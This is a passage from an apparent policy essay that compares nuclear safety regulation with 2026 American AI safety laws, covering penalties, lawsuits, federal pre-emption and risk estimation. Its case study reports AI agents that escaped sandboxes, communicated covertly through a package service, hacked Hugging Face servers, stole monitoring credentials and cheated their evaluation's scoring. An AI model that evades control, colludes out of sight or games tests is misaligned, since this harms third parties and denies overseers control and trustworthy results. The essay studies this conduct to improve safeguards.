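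The federal government has its own voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that it was described as a "statement of principles" committing the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord imposes no statutory duty or penalty.

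### Penalties

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the 2026 amendment. A company violates the law if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its framework. It has a defence against a false-statement charge if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable.

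California can seek up to $1 million per violation for much the same failures. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, at $500 million. The EU's maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

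Compliance with the RAISE Act does not protect a company from liability under other laws. The act states that its duties add to those in other laws, so a developer that followed its own framework could still face a claim over harm its model caused. Private citizens cannot sue under the act itself.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so it has the longest record of the state laws. The first public dispute came within weeks, over an allegation that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). In September a watchdog called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to for newer models, including on "loss of control" (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Neither claim has led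 to a reported penalty.

The Midas Project's September complaint depends on OpenAI having made the commitment. If OpenAI had promised less, the group would have had less to complain about, which may discourage developers from making specific promises. Customers, employees and other governments may still press developers to make them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, his two claims are that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance.

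These general laws long predate AI regulation, and they let the state argue that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate in themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court would have to weigh the two, which the framework duty does not require.

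The state wants an injunction and the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation, so it would have to prove 400 violations to reach the $1 million available for one violation of SB 53. The injunction could matter more than the money, because a judge could order the company to change how it tests models.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesman said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

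Advocacy groups including Public Citizen have prepared a similar case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites other alleged incidents, such as an agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

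### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The state laws therefore remain the main American rules written specifically for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine considers these laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since the developers operate in all three states.

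The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted, or overridden by federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, believes neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws. Pressure can still work without a ruling, as in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker, notice-based one before any court had decided the suits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

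The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the New York, California and Illinois laws.

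On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the bill a federal minimum. State laws more protective than the bill would survive, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

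Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a federal minimum more likely, although Trump could veto it. If it passed, someone would have to decide which state rules were "more protective". Illinois's audit requirement might qualify if the federal law required less auditing, but two laws that both require companies to write their own frameworks would be harder to compare.

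## What the nuclear experience implies for AI safety law

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to write safety plans and follow them. A developer could come to assume that following its plan makes it safe, as the Kemeny Commission thought utilities had done with the NRC's rules. No AI accident has led to a public inquiry as thorough as the Commission's, so there is less evidence about AI developers than about utilities. The best test so far is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

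### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent's code can reach. OpenAI had turned off internet access for many of these tasks, and agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. But agents sometimes need to install ordinary software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal package service, which could reach the internet.

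The agents got around both restrictions by leaving one another messages in the package service and making it pass their requests to the internet. The first message dates from 12 May and the first unintended internet access from 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

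The package service crashed on 4 July. The security team blocked a known route, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended access.

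Written controls were in place, but they did not contain the agents. The bans on communication and internet access both depended on the same package service, so they were open to a common-cause failure even though they looked like two layers of protection. Monitoring raised alarms, but staff misjudged the one in June. The agents also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool, so that layer was less independent than it seemed.

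This sequence resembles the warnings from Davis-Besse in 1977 more than a compliance mentality. Several people saw part of the danger, but nobody followed up until a decision was made. Nothing published suggests that staff let the evaluation continue because it satisfied a rule. Much of the account comes from OpenAI, which is defending a lawsuit over the incident. However, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

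### How far the 1979 diagnosis fits

In 1979 the "safety-related" label focused scrutiny on the equipment that engineers relied on in an accident, so the relief valve that helped to start one received less. AI laws use computing power and revenue to decide which developers get the most scrutiny. The model that drove the July break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the tests, so it was probably large enough to meet the computing-power threshold.

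The model's size may have mattered less than OpenAI's plan to use it only for internal research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the Californian and European rules in mind, applies its risk assessments to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. That exception may have included the July model. But laws that sort models and companies also direct attention away from supporting equipment, such as the package service that was the weak point in July. This closely resembles the case of the relief valve, but there is no evidence that a legal category caused OpenAI to neglect the service.

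The comparison with examinations has better support. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers may have failed to draw out an ability, and that more capable models can detect tests and adapt to them. In July some agents found the published paper and code behind their evaluation. Most agents already had the correct answer through cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. In another case, an agent copied a program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward.

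Metropolitan Edison's operators took a weak examination honestly, but an AI agent can search for the marking scheme. OpenAI arguably still learned what it wanted to know from this evaluation, since the agents plainly could exploit security flaws. Cheating on a test of ability can itself demonstrate a dangerous skill. That defense doesn't extend to tests of whether a model behaves well, because a model could pass them by behaving well only when it recognizes a test.

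Evidence about audits is mostly indirect, because Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028. An auditor who read the sandbox settings in June would have found internet access switched off. The auditor would have had to search the logs or try to get out of a sandbox to learn that agents were online anyway. NRC inspectors had the same problem when they read signed pump tests without looking at the valves. Auditing is also difficult, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, because a company's own auditors have good access but little independence, and outside auditors have the reverse.

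OpenAI published its framework on 28 May, two days after the first unintended internet access. OpenAI (2026) said the document explained how its practices aligned with emerging legal requirements, while a separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and included practices beyond those the law required. This counts against a simple charge of compliance mentality, because the company did not present the legal requirements as sufficient. But if regulators and auditors mainly check the document written for them, they may miss failures in the practices that matter more. The incident is evidence that a company can publish a framework while its controls are failing, but not that anyone thought having the framework made the company safe.

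### What an outcome-based law would need

A law that limited risk directly would avoid some of these problems, since a company could not satisfy it just by writing and following a document. Legislators would first have to agree on a harm to measure and how much of it to accept. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), an AI Now Institute report, draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis in the 1960s. It distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. Starr held that thresholds cannot be separated from public attitudes, so engineers cannot set them by calculation alone. The report also warns that AI companies' demand for electricity is putting pressure on nuclear regulators to accept more risk.

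Legislators could not simply borrow the NRC's numbers. The 1986 limit on prompt deaths, about 5 in 10 million a year, applies only within a mile of a reactor, and few people live that close. An AI system has no site boundary. If the same limit covered all 340 million Americans, it would permit

340,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 170 expected deaths a year.

A system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, so it would pass. An AI law would therefore need a separate limit on very large accidents, which the NRC never quantified. It would also have to specify whether the limit applied to each model or to all of them together. Fifty models, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an accident, would together have a yearly chance of about 1 in 200.

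*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds such as a level of hacking skill, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still unreliable. The NRC did something similar when it used core damage frequency as a proxy for cancer risk. But the NRC could calculate how a damaged core might harm the public, and nobody can yet calculate with similar confidence how a test score leads to deaths. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate and argues that developers too often present the scores as the result.

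The law would also need an accepted model of how harm arises. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted PRA for this purpose. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and access, and trace paths from these features to harms in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands, which may each span a factor of ten, avoid implying more certainty than the assessors have, but they make a limit hard to enforce. If an assessment puts a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 and the legal limit is 1 in 30,000, nobody can tell whether the system complies.

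Analysts have little failure data to narrow these bands. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concludes that early AI estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement, and cites the NRC's use of such judgement as a precedent. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because reactor experts can draw on thousands of reactor-years of records about pumps, valves and operators.

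Finally, someone in government must be able to check the analysis. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance before certifying a system for use. This divides the work sensibly, but the regulator still has to notice what the developer left out. Even with decades of reactor experience, the NRC accepted a risk estimate for Davis-Besse that omitted corrosion.

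### One estimate and its uncertainty

The most detailed attempt so far comes from SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

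first without AI and then with it. One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses by skilled criminal groups of about ten people. In these attacks, criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment.

The researchers had no reliable count of attempts, because criminals don't publish their failures. They estimated the number for one group in three ways:

- The time each attack takes suggests about 150 attempts a year.
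- Known successes, at three or four per person and a success rate of about 10 percent, suggest about 350.
- A group that needs one ransom a month, when 10 percent of attacks succeed and 30 percent of those victims pay, would have to make 12 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 400.

They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. They also assumed that there were about 200 such groups. At a 10 percent success rate, this gives

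200 × 200 × 0.1 = 4,000

successful attacks a year, but the range for attempts alone stretches the answer from 1,500 to 10,000. That is the uncertainty in one factor before AI enters the calculation.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine took part. The experts judged how each factor would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve progressively harder test problems. They discussed their answers and revised them. For each step of an attack, they estimated the chance of success given that the previous step had succeeded, as in an event tree. Their estimates still varied widely, especially for quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert seems to have ignored the starting value and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer whether the AI could solve only easy problems or hard ones too.

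The researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The other eight scenarios used only simulated experts. Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine results. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates.

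Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using the estimates for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. The Lewis group gave the NRC much the same advice about the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1978. If a law set a limit on added harm, a developer could pass or fail depending on whose estimates it used. The estimates are still useful because they make the disagreement visible. Someone who doubts the result can ask why the researchers chose 200 attempts when two of their three methods gave 350 or more.

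All nine scenarios start with human attackers. The July incident began with agents that no person had directed to attack Hugging Face, so the study would have assigned it no risk even if its estimates for all nine scenarios had been perfect.

### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most cover the invention of the bomb, rivalry between states or international agreements. A small, fairly new group covers domestic safety regulation, including the NRC's. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic about building on proven methods. Its proposals are mostly untried on AI, so the optimism rests on how well the methods worked elsewhere.

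Hatz replies to critics of the nuclear analogy that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good argument for studying nuclear regulation, though not for copying it.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities. Much of their argument is about weapons and has little bearing on power plants, but they also point out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. No regulator could shut down thousands of private copies of a model the way the NRC can order a reactor to shut down, so any effective check would have to come before release.

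An engineer might object that PRA depends on a fixed design with separate parts, and that analysts cannot divide a trained model in this way. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The objection applies less to the equipment around a model, much of which is conventional. Analysts could have drawn a fault tree for OpenAI's sandboxes, and it would have shown that a single failure, in the package service, defeated two protections. Such analysis works best for models inside a company's own systems, and is much less helpful for a model that millions of people use for purposes its developer never considered.

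Intelligent adversaries are a harder problem. A pump does not look for the valve that someone left open. Suppose a sandbox has 100 possible ways out, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being open. An agent that tries one at random escapes 1 percent of the time. If agents try all of them and share what they find, the chance that at least one route is open is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63 percent. Ordinary failure rates would therefore greatly understate the danger. Nuclear regulation does have a method for this type of threat, which is to stage mock attacks on plants instead of estimating how often attackers will come. AI developers already run similar exercises, but a team of human testers may miss routes that a large group of agents would find.

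AI also changes faster than regulators usually work. The NRC took seven years to write Part 53 after Congress ordered it. Murray and colleagues based their estimates on the best systems of October 2025, and the break-in at Hugging Face came nine months later. Rules about results stay relevant longer than rules about methods, but the estimates behind them would need frequent revision. Updating them every five years, as Part 53 requires for risk evaluations, would be far too slow.

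The shortage of comparable accidents is the least convincing objection, because reactors had the same problem in 1979. The NRC responded by studying accident precursors. AI developers have many precursors too, including the losses of control that OpenAI reported to California, and regulators could study them if the law required companies to report them. Ortega, in a work included in Hatz's review, recommends deciding in advance which events companies must report. Regulators would learn more from near misses about how agents escape than about how often an escape would become a catastrophe.

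### Principles, plans and safety cases

Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argued that governments should start with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and quickly build up their own expertise. Regulators could then write more specific rules as they learned which precautions worked. Schuett and colleagues assumed that the risks were poorly understood, safety practices were immature, and developers were best placed to improve those practices. American states have since adopted the flexibility of this approach without much of the close supervision. This is risky because a vague principle constrains a company only if someone can judge how the company applies it.

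Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, defend management-based regulation for similar reasons. They consider AI too varied and changeable for fixed barriers, and prefer a "leash" that gives developers room to move under human oversight. Touzet and colleagues disagree in part. They found that nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations all combine calculated risks with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Current AI models are too opaque to support many such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues want more research on systems that engineers can prove safe. The two positions are compatible if governments set firm limits on the equipment around a model and give developers more freedom in how they train it.

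Others would require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the method as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough, and OpenAI made its own proposal in September 2026. A safety case has claims, evidence for each claim, and reasoning that connects them. For the July tests, one claim would have been that agents could not reach the internet, and the evidence might have been that OpenAI had switched off access. A good reviewer would then have asked what else the sandbox could connect to, and would have learned about the package service.

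A safety case, the argument that a system is safe, depends on the people preparing it to question whether that is true. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, and that the work had become largely a paperwork exercise. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that developers may define the context too narrowly, and that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. Touzet and colleagues think that a safety case should draw on a risk model but cannot replace one, because the people who write it aim to show that a system is safe and do not try to list everything that could go wrong.

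### When each kind of rule works best

Prescriptive rules suit precautions that experts already understand, inspectors can check and developers will still need when the technology changes. The July incident suggests several. The law could require developers to try to break out of a sandbox before using it, stop a run when an agent leaves its permitted area, report every escape to a regulator whether or not it causes harm, and give agents an acceptable way to abandon a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. A rule requiring OpenAI to block one particular route would have been useless within days.

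The yearly risk of catastrophe fails two of the NRC's conditions for a performance-based rule, since regulators cannot measure it directly and missing the target could be a disaster. Detecting escapes could meet both conditions. A regulator could stage harmless simulated escapes and require a company to stop them within an hour at least 95 percent of the time. By the 3/n rule, 60 drills without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the company misses fewer than 5 percent of escapes like those in the drills. The regulator would have to keep varying the drills, or companies would prepare for the drill instead of a real escape.

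By Coglianese and Lazer's test, management-based rules are the better choice for most decisions about training and testing advanced models, where developers know far more than the government. These rules work only if the regulator can reject a weak plan and check that the company follows a good one.

Licensing makes sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse, and publishing a dangerous model's weights is the clearest case. Klyman and Piliero propose requiring rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before companies deploy advanced commercial systems, with standards like those for research on lethal pathogens. They also note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an AI equivalent of the NRC. A licence required only for public release would not have covered the July model, so licensing might have to extend to some internal tests. It also needs a standard for approval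 and staff who can apply it. Without them, the government would add delay and put its authority behind the developer's own analysis.

A general duty to avoid unreasonable risk is useful for dangers that no rule anticipated, because a court can judge a company's precautions after something goes wrong. But it is a weak safeguard against a catastrophe whose damages would exceed what the company could pay.

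AI safety law should not set numerical limits on catastrophic risk until separate teams, working from the same evidence, can produce estimates that fall on the same side of the limit. The estimates from human and simulated experts in the ransomware study differed too much to meet that test. Until estimates improve, regulators can use them to decide which precautions to require first and where to send inspectors, but should not accept a low risk estimate as a reason to drop a precaution.
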